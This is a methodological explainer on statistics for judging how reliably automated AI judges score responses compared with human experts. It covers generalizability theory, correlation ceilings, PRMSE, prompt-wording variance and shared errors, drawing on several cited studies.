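Studies seem to disagree about whether it is better to rate more items or to collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once gave consistently more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many twice. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make comparisons between two models more reproducible.

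The number of ratings needed depends largely on what the evaluation is meant to match. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated a model whose answers matched those of human raters and a worse one with 30% of its answers altered at random. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that could tell the two apart. On DICES, a set of 350 conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety, comparing majority labels took 5,000 ratings, with 40 for each conversation. Comparing the full distribution of labels took 1,000, with 100 for each conversation. On a set of social media comments, where the same raters had worked through batches of 20, the majority comparison did best with a single rating of each comment.

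A developer who wants a judge to reproduce the spread of opinion needs many ratings of at least some responses, because four are too few to distinguish a 60–40 split from a 75–25 one. The budget of 1,000 ratings shouldn't be taken too literally, however, because at 100 ratings each it covers only ten conversations, a very small sample of what people ask a chatbot.

Pandita and colleagues also found that treating every rating as if it came from a new person underestimates how many ratings are needed. For the majority comparison on the social media comments, the required number was 500 ratings under that assumption and 2,500 when the simulation kept each batch with its own raters.

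### Essay scores from people and from AI

When several facets vary, a D study divides each component by the number of conditions the design averages over. For the student essays in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, this means dividing the student × task component by the number of tasks and the student × rater component by the number of raters. Song and colleagues projected the generalizability of 16 designs, with one to four raters and one to four tasks of each type (stories and emails).

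With two raters and two tasks of each type, the coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. Recalculating from the study's rounded components gives the same human figure but about 0.68 for the AI raters. Adding a second rater brought the largest gain, and a third added little. A single human rater needed at least four tasks of each type to reach 0.8, while two human raters needed two of each.

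In the email study, adding raters soon stops helping much. With two human raters and two emails, the coefficient was 0.72. The published variance components imply that doubling the raters would raise it to 0.74, while doubling the emails would raise it to 0.82. With two emails, even an unlimited number of raters would raise it only to 0.77, because the student × task component was 0.297 and only more emails can reduce its contribution to the error.

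An ordinary correlation between raters doesn't show how much scores vary across tasks, because both raters score the same task. Song and colleagues estimated this correlation for human raters at 0.75 for stories and 0.85 for emails. When the scores had to generalize to other tasks as well, the reliability of one rating of one task was 0.57 for stories and 0.54 for emails, so it was slightly lower for emails even though raters agreed more on them.

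They also combined human and AI raters. One human with two AI raters was more reliable than three AI raters. On the emails, however, one human with one AI rater did better than one human with two, because the average weighted all raters equally and the second AI rater reduced the human's influence on it. All these projections are rough because they are based on 30 students and two human raters.

### Errors that more experts cannot remove

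Brennan gives an example of how a narrow choice of tasks lowers dependability. In a Californian science assessment, students rotated through hands-on tasks such as identifying a rock or finding out why fish were dying in a lake. Five tasks with three raters each gave a dependability of 0.70, while ten tasks with one rater each gave 0.80 with a third fewer ratings. This was because the raters hardly differed, but a student who did well on one task often did badly on another.

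The same limit applies in the other direction, when a single judge scores everything. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, treated AI systems as the object of measurement and had nine language models score 42 systems. More questions can't average out one judge's favouritism towards certain systems, so reliability can't exceed

σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)]

On MT-Bench questions, this limit was 0.60 across all nine judges, including a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 across the six current models. Having one human expert score every response would impose the same kind of limit. When the judges chose between two systems' answers, the limit rose to 0.99, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

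Reliability coefficients cannot detect a bias that all raters share, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. Stanford AIMS Lab makes this point about AI judges, and it holds for experts too. Suppose every expert in a profession scores longer answers higher, length has nothing to do with quality, and this habit accounts for 0.20 of the 1.00 response component in the running example. A D study would still predict a coefficient of 0.83 for four experts and 0.99 for a hundred. But the panel's average could never correlate with quality above 0.89 (√0.80), however many experts joined. Neither coefficient would change if the whole profession were also half a point too lenient.

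Asking the same judge again also doesn't show whether its scores are accurate. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score essays repeatedly and found that two scores or fewer were enough for a dependability of 0.80. That figure measures only a judge's consistency with itself. On three of the four sets of English essays, the judges were less accurate than a second trained human.

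To find a bias that the experts share, the developer needs evidence from outside the panel, such as ratings from experts with different training or independently established answers. If the developer suspects a bias toward longer answers, they can write short and padded versions of the same answer, randomly assign each expert one version, and compare the average scores.

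## Calculating the highest agreement a judge can reach

A judge that gave every response its exact universe score would still not agree perfectly with the experts, because their ratings contain noise. The ceiling is the highest agreement with the recorded ratings that a given kind of judge could reach. Without knowing the ceiling, a developer can't tell whether a correlation of 0.70 comes from a mediocre judge or from noisy experts.

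### From reliability to a ceiling

Let T be a response's universe score and Y the expert score the developer compares the judge with, either one rating or an average. Y is T plus an error that is uncorrelated with T, so the covariance of T and Y is simply the variance of T. A perfect judge outputs T, and its correlation with Y is

σ²(T) / [σ(T) × σ(Y)] = σ(T) / σ(Y) = √reliability

because the reliability of Y is σ²(T)/σ²(Y). In the running example, one expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.56 for ranking responses and the mean of four has 0.83. The ceilings are therefore 0.75 and 0.91.

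A judge may also make random errors of its own. If these errors are as large as one expert's and independent of the panel's, the judge's expected correlation with Y is √(reliability of one expert × reliability of Y). Uto calls this the "human-like ceiling", but a judge with smaller errors can exceed it.

| Compared with | Another expert, or a judge as noisy as one | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.56 | 0.75 |
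| Mean of four experts | 0.68 | 0.91 |

In the managerial study described earlier, pairs of experts correlated at only 0.158. By this formula, an extra expert would correlate at about 0.34 with the mean of the 16, so the judge had to exceed 0.34 to do better than a typical expert. The extra expert must not belong to the panel, because including their own rating in the average inflates the correlation. In the running example, an expert correlates at 0.82 with the average of all four experts, but at 0.66 with the average of the other three.

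*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) checked the formula on recordings of English learners, each scored by about 80 trained raters. A single rater's fluency scores had a reliability of 0.371 and the average of all the raters had 0.979, which predicts a correlation of 0.60 between a single rater and the average. The measured correlation was 0.62. The median rater reached 0.73, so a minority of very noisy raters probably lowered the overall correlation. Uehara's automated scorer, which combines speech timing with one language model's judgment, reached 0.82 and did better than 81% of the raters.

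Leaving out the square root is an easy mistake. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of semantic representations, uses the square root of the panel's reliability as its ceiling. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) describes the reliability itself as a "natural upper bound" on an ideal model's correlation with the average rating. That bound is too low because reliability is the expected correlation between the averages of two equally large panels, which both contain noise, whereas a perfect judge has none. In the running example, using the reliability itself would lower the ceiling from 0.91 to 0.83, and a judge at 0.85 would appear to exceed it.

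The reliability in these formulas is the generalizability coefficient if the same experts rated every response. If different experts rated different responses and nobody adjusted the scores for how harshly each expert rates, it is the dependability coefficient, which is lower.

### Correcting an observed correlation

Dividing a judge's observed correlation by the perfect judge's ceiling estimates the judge's correlation with the universe scores. Charles Spearman introduced this method, called correction for attenuation, in 1904. If a judge correlates at 0.70 with the mean of four experts, the corrected correlation is 0.70/0.91, or 0.77. The same judge would correlate at about 0.57 with a single expert, but the corrected correlation would still be 0.77.

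The developer should usually correct only for noise in the experts' ratings. Some versions of the formula also divide by the square root of the judge's reliability, to estimate how well the judge would agree with the experts if its scores had no random variation. But the judge's scores will have that variation in use, so correcting for it makes the judge look better than it is.

A low correlation can stay low after correcting for noise in the human ratings. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a single rating of how safe an image looked had a reliability of only 0.138. Averaging several ratings per image raised the ceiling to 0.737, but dividing the model's observed correlation of 0.262 by that ceiling gives just 0.355. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the model, even though the raters were very noisy.

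Correcting for low reliability also magnifies sampling error. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared 33 configurations of automated judges with workers who rated AI responses to tasks from occupations they had experience in. The average ratings for whole occupations had an estimated reliability of 0.093, which implies a ceiling of about 0.3 on a judge's correlation with them. Correcting for this would more than triple every observed correlation, along with its sampling error. Lyu and Thompson caution that the estimate doesn't apply to other levels of aggregation. They had only one rating of each response, so they couldn't calculate a ceiling for single responses. They could still measure whether each judge scored higher or lower than the workers on average, because random noise doesn't bias that difference.

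### A judge modelled on particular experts

The ceiling of 0.75 with one expert is for a judge that knows only the universe scores. A judge modelled on expert A, perhaps with A's past ratings as examples in its prompt, could also learn opinions that other experts don't share. In the running example, repeated ratings split the remainder into 0.50 for stable disagreement and 0.30 for inconsistency. A judge that perfectly reproduced A's settled view of every response would capture 1.50 of the 1.80 variance in A's ratings. Its ceiling with A is √(1.50/1.80), or 0.91. (It is a coincidence that this equals the perfect judge's ceiling with the mean of four.)

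This judge would correlate at only 0.61 with any other expert, compared with 0.75 for a judge that gave universe scores. Unless the result is due to chance, a judge that correlates at 0.85 with A must have learned some of A's personal views. That is good if the judge will stand in for A, but bad if it is supposed to represent the profession.

A judge can also learn the quirks of a whole panel. In the average of four experts' scores, stable disagreement contributes a variance of 0.50/4, or 0.125, and inconsistency contributes 0.075. A judge that reproduced these four experts' settled views could reach a correlation of √(1.125/1.20), or 0.97, with their average. This is the right ceiling for a permanent panel, such as an examination board. For any other panel, a correlation above 0.91 suggests that the judge may have been fitted too closely to these experts. The developer can check this by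 comparing the judge with experts who took no part in the calibration.

The developer needs repeated ratings to calculate any of these ceilings. With one rating per expert, the developer knows only that the ceiling for a judge modelled on A is between 0.75 (if the whole remainder is inconsistency) and 1.00 (if it is all stable disagreement).

### Pass-or-fail labels

Suppose half of the responses deserve a pass, and each expert is right about 85% of them, independently of the other experts. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of the time, giving a kappa of 0.49. A perfect judge agrees with an expert whenever the expert is right, so it reaches 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.70, which is the square root of the kappa between experts.

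Human agreement is therefore not the ceiling. If a judge is right with probability p and its errors are independent of the expert's, then

agreement = 0.85p + 0.15(1 − p)

A judge that agrees with an expert 80% of the time must be right on (0.80 − 0.15)/0.70, or 93%, of responses. It is still wrong on about 7% of them, even though it agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other.

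Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found journal articles, university lectures and online posts claiming that a model can't outperform human agreement, even though an earlier review had identified 20 systems that had done so. They tested the claim by simulating two annotators who labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on a single measured variable. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels had an average kappa of 0.35 with the annotators, who had a kappa of 0.16 with each other. The model did better because it always chose the more likely label, whereas the annotators often didn't.

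The model's advantage grew when the annotators had different thresholds for a positive label, because the model learned a compromise between them. The advantage shrank when the annotators also used a second variable that the model wasn't given, and in some settings the model fell below human agreement. An automated judge could lose its advantage in the same way if the experts can open an attached spreadsheet but the judge receives only the text.

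Errors in human labels can lower the measured agreement of even an excellent judge. Resnick and colleagues consider a classifier that is right 99% of the time and human raters who mislabel 20% of positive items and 30% of negative ones. They calculate that the classifier would agree with a single rater on 74% of items and with the majority of five raters on 88%.

The ceiling of 85% also assumes that every response is equally hard. Suppose instead that experts are always right on 49% of responses and guess pass or fail at random on the other 51%. They still agree with each other 74.5% of the time, but now a judge can agree with a randomly chosen expert at most 74.5% of the time, because it can't predict random guesses. When two experts agree on 74.5% of labels, the ceiling could therefore be anywhere from 74.5% to 85%. Finding out where it lies takes a lot of data, because the two cases produce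 similar labels. Four experts would be unanimous on 52% of responses if all were equally hard, and on 55% if the experts guessed on 51% of them.

If we ignore ties, the same calculation gives GDPval a ceiling between 70.8% and about 82%. The lower figure is how often the experts agreed with each other. GDPval's automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, so it was between 5 and 17 points below the ceiling. GDPval reports the gap as "only 5%", which is the most favourable end of that range.

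### Ceilings and real scores on two sets of essays

Uto extended the correlation ceilings to quadratic weighted kappa. Kappa and correlation are approximately equal when the model's scores have the same mean and standard deviation as the experts' scores, so their ceilings are approximately equal too. In a simulation with 1,000 responses scored from 0 to 10, the noisiest pair of raters had a kappa of 0.48 with each other. The ceiling calculated from the formula was 0.81, and perfect scores reached 0.80.

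Uto then calculated ceilings for two public essay datasets, ASAP and ELLIPSE, in which each essay has two human ratings. ASAP has eight sets of English essays, one for each writing prompt. ELLIPSE has essays by English learners, scored on six traits such as grammar and cohesion. The target for both datasets was the mean or sum of the two ratings. The scoring models, BERT, NPCR and MTAA, were trained on human-scored essays, unlike the prompted language models that most developers now use as judges. BERT is an older, general-purpose language model, while NPCR and MTAA are stronger systems designed for scoring.

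| Average quadratic weighted kappa | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters with each other | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Ceiling for a model as noisy as one rater | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Ceiling for a perfect model | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| BERT | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger model (NPCR on ASAP, MTAA on ELLIPSE) | 0.817 | 0.685 |

BERT scored 0.17 below the perfect model's ceiling on ASAP and 0.28 below it on ELLIPSE, even though it reached the level of human agreement on ASAP and exceeded it on ELLIPSE. NPCR did better than a model as noisy as one rater on five of the eight ASAP sets, and MTAA did so on all six ELLIPSE traits. These results are good evidence that NPCR and MTAA could match a single rater, but they don't show that the models had no room to improve.

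The two stronger models are also closer when each is measured against its ceiling. NPCR's kappa was 0.13 higher than MTAA's, but NPCR reached 88% of its ceiling and MTAA reached 84%, so most of the gap probably came from the noisier ELLIPSE ratings. This comparison is rough because NPCR's published result used slightly different target scores and MTAA's used a different selection of test essays.

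### PRMSE

A corrected correlation can't detect a judge that scores every response a point too low. Researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, developed a measure that can. The proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE, compares the judge's errors with those of a judge that gives every response the average score:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared difference between judge and universe score) / σ²(T)

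A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0. The average squared difference between the judge's scores and the experts' mean includes the noise in that mean, so subtracting the variance of that noise gives an estimate of the judge's own error, even though the universe scores can't be observed.

Suppose the developer in the running example has adjusted for severity, and the judge's average squared difference from the mean of the four experts is 0.61. Noise accounts for 0.80/4, or 0.20, of this, and the remaining 0.41 is the judge's error. The universe scores have a variance of 1.00, so PRMSE is 1 − 0.41/1.00, or 0.59.

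Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, split PRMSE into three parts:

PRMSE = ρ² − (difference in means)² / σ²(T) − [ρσ(T) − σ(J)]² / σ²(T)

Here ρ is the corrected correlation and σ(J) is the standard deviation of the judge's scores. In the example, ρ is 0.77 and ρ² is 0.59, so the other two terms do not lower this judge's PRMSE. If the judge scored every response half a point lower, its PRMSE would fall to 0.34 but the correlation would stay the same.

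The last term is zero when the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.77, compared with 1.00 for the universe scores. An imperfect judge makes smaller errors on average if its scores stay closer to the mean. Stretching them to a standard deviation of 1.00 would lower PRMSE to 0.53. But quadratic weighted kappa is highest when the judge's scores spread as widely as the ratings do, so maximising it requires a different adjustment from maximising PRMSE.

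### How PRMSE behaves when the raters are noisy

In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) simulated 10,000 responses with known true scores, 200 human raters and 25 scoring systems. The raters formed four groups, with average correlations of 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80 between members of the same group. One system's scores accounted for 80% of the variance in the true scores. Their mean correlation with the average of two raters' scores was 0.69 for the noisiest group and 0.86 for the most consistent.

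Comparing each result with human agreement didn't solve the problem. The same system exceeded human agreement by 0.05 with some pairs of raters and by 0.30 with others. Noisy raters make a system look better relative to humans, because noise lowers the raters' agreement with each other more than it lowers their agreement with the system. PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82 for every group. It also ranked the 25 systems correctly when different pairs of raters had scored them, while the usual statistics did not.

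For this stability, Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 double-scored responses, or perhaps 500 if the raters' scores correlate above 0.65. These numbers apply whatever share of the whole set they make up. They also advise choosing the responses at random and having many raters share the work, so that one person's severity doesn't affect every score.

The table gives the range of PRMSE values, from lowest to highest, that one system received from different pairs of raters.

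| Correlation between raters | 100 double-scored responses | 500 responses | 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Few developers can pay for 1,000 double-scored responses from specialists. The mixed design in the previous section, with 250 responses and 400 ratings, gave a corrected correlation of 0.77 with a standard error of 0.049. The square of that correlation has a 95% interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.74. This estimate is precise enough to reject a very poor judge, but not to choose between judges at 0.60 and 0.70.

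*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports PRMSE for four language models on school tests from Massachusetts. Most results are based on 110 to 310 responses. On the writing part of the English tests, GPT-5 scored 0.23 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.67, a gap that is probably too large to be due to chance. On the reading part, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.94 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83, which is much weaker evidence of a difference.

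ETS's free software package RSMTool calculates PRMSE. Loukina and Madnani's *Source code for rsmtool.utils.prmse* accepts a mixture of single and multiple ratings, but some responses must have at least two ratings unless the developer supplies the experts' error variance from another source.

No PRMSE value guarantees that a judge is good enough. Casabianca and colleagues suggest 0.70 as a possible minimum, after degrading the automated scores for one question in an English test and recalculating the students' results. In a shortened version of the test, the question was worth about 9% of the points. Degraded scores with a PRMSE of around 0.5 put about 10% of students at a different performance level than human scoring did, compared with 1% for the original automated scores. A minimum of 0.70 is probably too lenient for a judge that supplies the whole score instead of 9% of it.

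PRMSE can also conflict with other statistics. Casabianca and colleagues mention one question with a PRMSE of 0.25 but a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference in means. If the human ratings had no noise and the two sets of scores had the same spread, a kappa of 0.86 would give a PRMSE of 1 − 2 × 0.14, or 0.72, and noise in the ratings would raise it. The 0.25 therefore seems more likely to come from an estimation problem or a failed assumption than from a bad scoring model. When the two statistics differ this much, the developer should check the error variance before rejecting the judge.

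### When the judge and the experts make the same mistakes

All of these corrections assume that the judge's errors are independent of the experts' errors. In Resnick and colleagues' earlier example, 90% agreement with labels that were 90% accurate was consistent with a true accuracy of either 80% or 100%. Assuming independence gives 100%, the more favorable of the two estimates.

For pass-or-fail labels, the limits are easy to calculate. If the experts are right with probability q and agree with the judge with probability A, and A is no greater than q, then

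A + q − 1 ≤ judge's accuracy ≤ A + 1 − q

The lower limit applies if the judge repeats all the experts' mistakes, and the upper limit if it repeats none. For the judge that agrees with 80% of labels from experts who are right 85% of the time, the limits are 65% and 95%. The 93% calculated earlier is near the top of this range.

A developer can narrow the range by investigating a sample of responses to establish the right answers, but not by collecting more ratings from the same kind of expert. If the experts are wrong on 15% of responses and the judge on 7%, and their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong on about 1%, or about five in a sample of 500. Finding 20 would be strong evidence that they share a source of error, such as a plausible claim that neither checked.

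A bias that all the experts share causes a similar problem with numerical scores. In the previous section's example, the experts' habit of rewarding length accounted for 0.20 of the response component of 1.00. A judge that measured quality perfectly and ignored length would correlate at √(0.80/1.20), or 0.82, with the mean of four experts, while one that also rewarded length exactly as the experts do would reach 0.91. After correction, the figures are 0.89 and 1.00, so the developer would choose the biased judge and believe it was perfect. Uto similarly warns that shared biases can make an ideal model's real ceiling lower than the calculated one.

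### Corrected values above 1

When a corrected correlation exceeds 1, the maximum for a true correlation, the cause is often chance. In the running example, the reliability of the four experts' mean could plausibly lie between 0.77 and 0.88, which puts the ceiling between 0.88 and 0.94. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.92 by that ceiling gives a corrected value between 0.98 and 1.05. PRMSE can exceed 1 for the same reason. In Loukina and colleagues' simulation, some values were around 1.6 with 100 double-scored responses and the noisiest raters.

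A value above 1 can also mean that the judge has learned the panel's own opinions. For example, a correlation of 0.95 with the mean of the four experts becomes 1.04 after correction. This can happen without sampling error, because a judge modelled on that panel can reach a correlation of 0.97 with its mean. Comparing the judge with new experts would show whether this is the cause.

The reliability estimate may also come from a different pool of responses than the one used to measure the judge. In the running example, the correlation between two experts fell from 0.56 to 0.24 when the responses varied less. If the developer took the reliability from that narrower set but measured the judge on the original responses, a correlation of 0.57 with one expert would be corrected to about 1.17. The developer can avoid this by estimating the reliability and the judge's correlation from the same responses,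 or from two random samples of the same pool.

Developers shouldn't round a corrected value above 1 down to 1, because that hides the warning. They can report it as calculated, along with the uncorrected correlation and a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the reliability. They can get the interval by resampling the responses with replacement a few thousand times and recalculating the uncorrected correlation and the reliability each time. If most of the interval is above 1, chance is an unlikely explanation, and developers should look for a failed assumption before trusting the judge.

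## Measuring and adjusting the judge's own scoring

A judge may fall short of its ceiling because it is too severe, consistently misreads certain responses, or gives scores that change from one run to the next. Experts make the same kinds of error, and a developer can measure the judge's errors the same way, by treating it as another rater in a G study. Judges are much cheaper to study than experts. Sunkavalli made 110,571 requests to 12 language models for about $460.

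### Separating runs, wordings and models

A judge's score can depend on the run, since language models usually generate text partly at random, on the wording of the prompt, and on the underlying model. The developer has to vary each of these to estimate its variance component. Suppose a developer writes ten versions of the scoring instruction that all mean the same thing, and runs each version twice on the same 100 responses. Each score is then a sum:

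score = mean + response + wording + response × wording + run

The wording term is how lenient or severe one version of the prompt is overall. The response × wording term is how far that version favours a particular response, and the run term is whatever changes when the developer sends the same prompt again. As with an expert's repeated ratings, the run component is half the average squared difference between two runs. To get the other components, the developer averages the two runs and applies the mean-square formulas, with wordings in place of experts. The remainder from that calculation still contains half the run component, so the developer subtracts that half to get the response × wording component.

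Suppose the variance components are 0.04 for wording, 0.10 for response × wording and 0.05 for runs. Averaging ten runs would cut the run component to 0.005, but the other 0.14 would remain if the judge used a single fixed prompt.

If the judge uses only one wording, the wording's effect on severity is the same for every score and becomes part of the mean. Its effect on particular responses looks like a real difference between those responses. No formula can separate out either effect, however many responses the judge scores.

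Louis Yiven Zhu's *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* simulates this design with 210 responses and three wordings. In one scenario, the judge always repeated its scores exactly but was more severe under some wordings than others. Varying the wording revealed these differences in severity, and dependability averaged 0.87. But it mostly ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 across individual simulated studies, so Zhu considers three wordings too few. At Sunkavalli's average price, the 2,000 scores in the ten-wording design would cost about $8.

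Rewording a judge's prompt can change its labels much more than rerunning the same prompt. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, used GPT-4.1 to label whether later papers had answered 90 research questions in astronomy. Two reruns of the same prompt had kappas of 0.95 and 0.91 with the original labels. An equivalent rewrite of the prompt had a kappa of 0.68, and replacing the label names with neutral codes while keeping their definitions gave a kappa of 0.57.

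Some judges change their verdicts even when nothing is reworded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict. Switching to an equivalent prompt also changed the most common verdict in 25% of cases, although only 20 were tested.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made small changes to a prompt, such as typos, line breaks and synonyms. They fitted a model with separate thresholds for each version of the prompt but one underlying quality for each response. This can show whether a change made the judge more severe or less able to tell good responses from bad ones. They treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. Zhu objects,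 with good reason, that the same judge would fall below 0.7 if the responses were similar enough in quality.

Technical faults can hide the run component altogether. Anand found that 99.8% of repeated requests returned a saved copy of an earlier answer, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. The response identifiers in the logs revealed the problem, so developers should record them.

A developer who will always use the same model can treat it as a fixed facet and correct its severity.

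### A coefficient that describes the responses

Developers sometimes try to measure a judge's reliability from a single set of its verdicts, with no experts or repeated runs. For a checklist of K yes-or-no items, one common choice is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of the total scores]

Here p is the share of responses that satisfy an item, and the sum covers all K items. KR-20 is high when responses that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others, and it has no term for the judge.

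Zhu tested it on 210 short answers to 15 science questions. He assembled each answer from prepared sentences, so he knew which of the ten checklist items it satisfied. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable verdicts on 180 answers and got 4.7% of the items wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct labels, so treating it as a measure of the judge's reliability would make even a judge with no errors look mediocre.

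KR-20 was low mainly because of how Zhu built the answers: satisfying one item did little to predict whether an answer satisfied the others. In simulations with the same 4.7% error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. The near-perfect match was also partly luck, because Haiku tended to make several errors on the same answer, which made its verdicts look more consistent. Errors scattered at random would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47.

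Zhu's remedy is to compute every statistic on the reference labels as well as on the judge's. For the version of dependability that takes a pass mark into account, Zhu found values of 0.60 for the judge and 0.54 for the correct labels with a pass mark of five items, although the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were right for 93% of the answers. This statistic can't be measuring accuracy, because error-free labels scored only 0.54. If the reference labels come from experts, noise in those labels affects the comparison, but it still shows roughly how much of a figure comes from the responses.

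Error rates for each checklist item are more useful. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the items that an answer didn't satisfy and rejected 0.1% of the items that it did satisfy. Each question had its own checklist, and five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer could start by rewriting those five.

### Severity, halo and repetition in 12 judges

Sunkavalli's audit covered 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination, with total scores from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, each scored by two trained raters. The 12 judges were models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. Each judge scored every essay three times, except for one that became unavailable before it could score the English essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

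| Source of variance in the ENEM scores | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essays and their topics | 14,552 | 60.2% |
| Judge severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge × essay and judge × topic | 3,716 | 15.4% |
| Repeated runs | 1,877 | 7.8% |

Llama 3.3 70B scored the ENEM essays 30 points above the human scores on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. Their correlations with the human scores were almost the same (0.50 and 0.53), and all 12 judges fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Choosing a judge by correlation would therefore have done almost nothing to control its severity, which varied across judges by 219 points. On the English essays, the standard deviation of the judges' severity was 8 to 15 times the value implied by the gap between the two trained raters.

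A judge's severity may also vary with essay quality. The judges averaged 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays and 216 points below on the strongest fifth. Some of this is an artefact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that an unusually harsh marker graded. For the English essays, Sunkavalli avoided this problem by sorting the essays by one rater's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other rater's. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

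Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression of a response influences scores that are meant to be separate, such as those for grammar and argument. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation between a rater's sub-scores after using a Rasch model to remove the effects of essay quality, rater severity and criterion difficulty. The judges showed less halo than trained humans when both scored two sets of English essays on the same criteria. The judges' median was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, while the human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. The planned comparison had pointed the other way, with an average of 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for the humans, but the judges had scored Portuguese essays and the humans English ones.

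Sunkavalli considers the question open, partly because the humans' values changed greatly when the model was fitted to them alone. However, asking for each sub-score in a separate request cut the median halo of six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16.

Averaging repeated runs helped very little. With three runs averaged, a judge's typical error against the human ENEM scores was 191 points. The variance table implies that even an unlimited number of runs would lower this only to about 189, because averaging removes neither a judge's overall severity nor any bias on a particular essay that persists across runs.

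Combining repeated runs helps more when a judge's verdicts are inconsistent. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models decide whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. Taking the majority verdict of three runs instead of a single run raised class-averaged accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, the least consistent model across runs, and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3, the most consistent.

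### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

In Sunkavalli's table, the judges agreed on the 60.2% of variation attributed to essays and topics. They may have recognised the same quality or made the same mistakes, and a variance decomposition without human ratings can't distinguish the two.

Boustanifar and Mansouri had seven models from different companies score 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, differences between calls that the models agreed on made up 34.4% of the variance, differences in how severely the models scored made up 33.4%, and the remainder was 32.2%. Averaging the seven models gave a generalizability of 0.84 and a dependability of 0.72. These coefficients describe how well the average would match the average of another seven similar models. On sentiment, pairs of models correlated at 0.85, but their average correlated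 at only 0.29 with a standard measure that counts positive and negative words. The word count can also be wrong, but the gap shows that high agreement among models doesn't guarantee agreement with other ways of measuring the same thing.

A developer who has both judges and experts can test for shared errors. If every rater's errors are independent, then

judge–expert correlation = √(judge–judge correlation × expert–expert correlation)

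A lower observed value suggests that the judges share something the experts don't, or that the experts share something the judges don't. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports all three correlations for five models and three human raters who scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The "expected" column applies the formula to the paper's figures.

| Criterion | Between judges | Between humans | Expected, judge with human | Observed |
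|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as the humans did, but they agreed much less with the humans. The gap was smaller for task quality, which raters could check against stated requirements.

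Mao's astronomy pilot shows the same pattern with newer models. A non-expert, a professional annotation team and five language models labelled the 90 questions. The non-expert and the professional team had a kappa of only 0.17 with each other. The models' kappas with the professional team ranged from 0.17 to 0.26, so they matched the professionals at least as well as the non-expert did. The two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a kappa of 0.60 with each other. If errors were independent, these two models would each have a kappa of roughly 0.32 with the humans, but each had 0.21 with the professionals and 0.02 with the non-expert.

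Mao concludes that the labels were too poorly defined for anyone to apply consistently, which seems right given how little the humans agreed. A developer who had checked only whether the two models agreed would have reported agreement of 0.60 and missed the problem.

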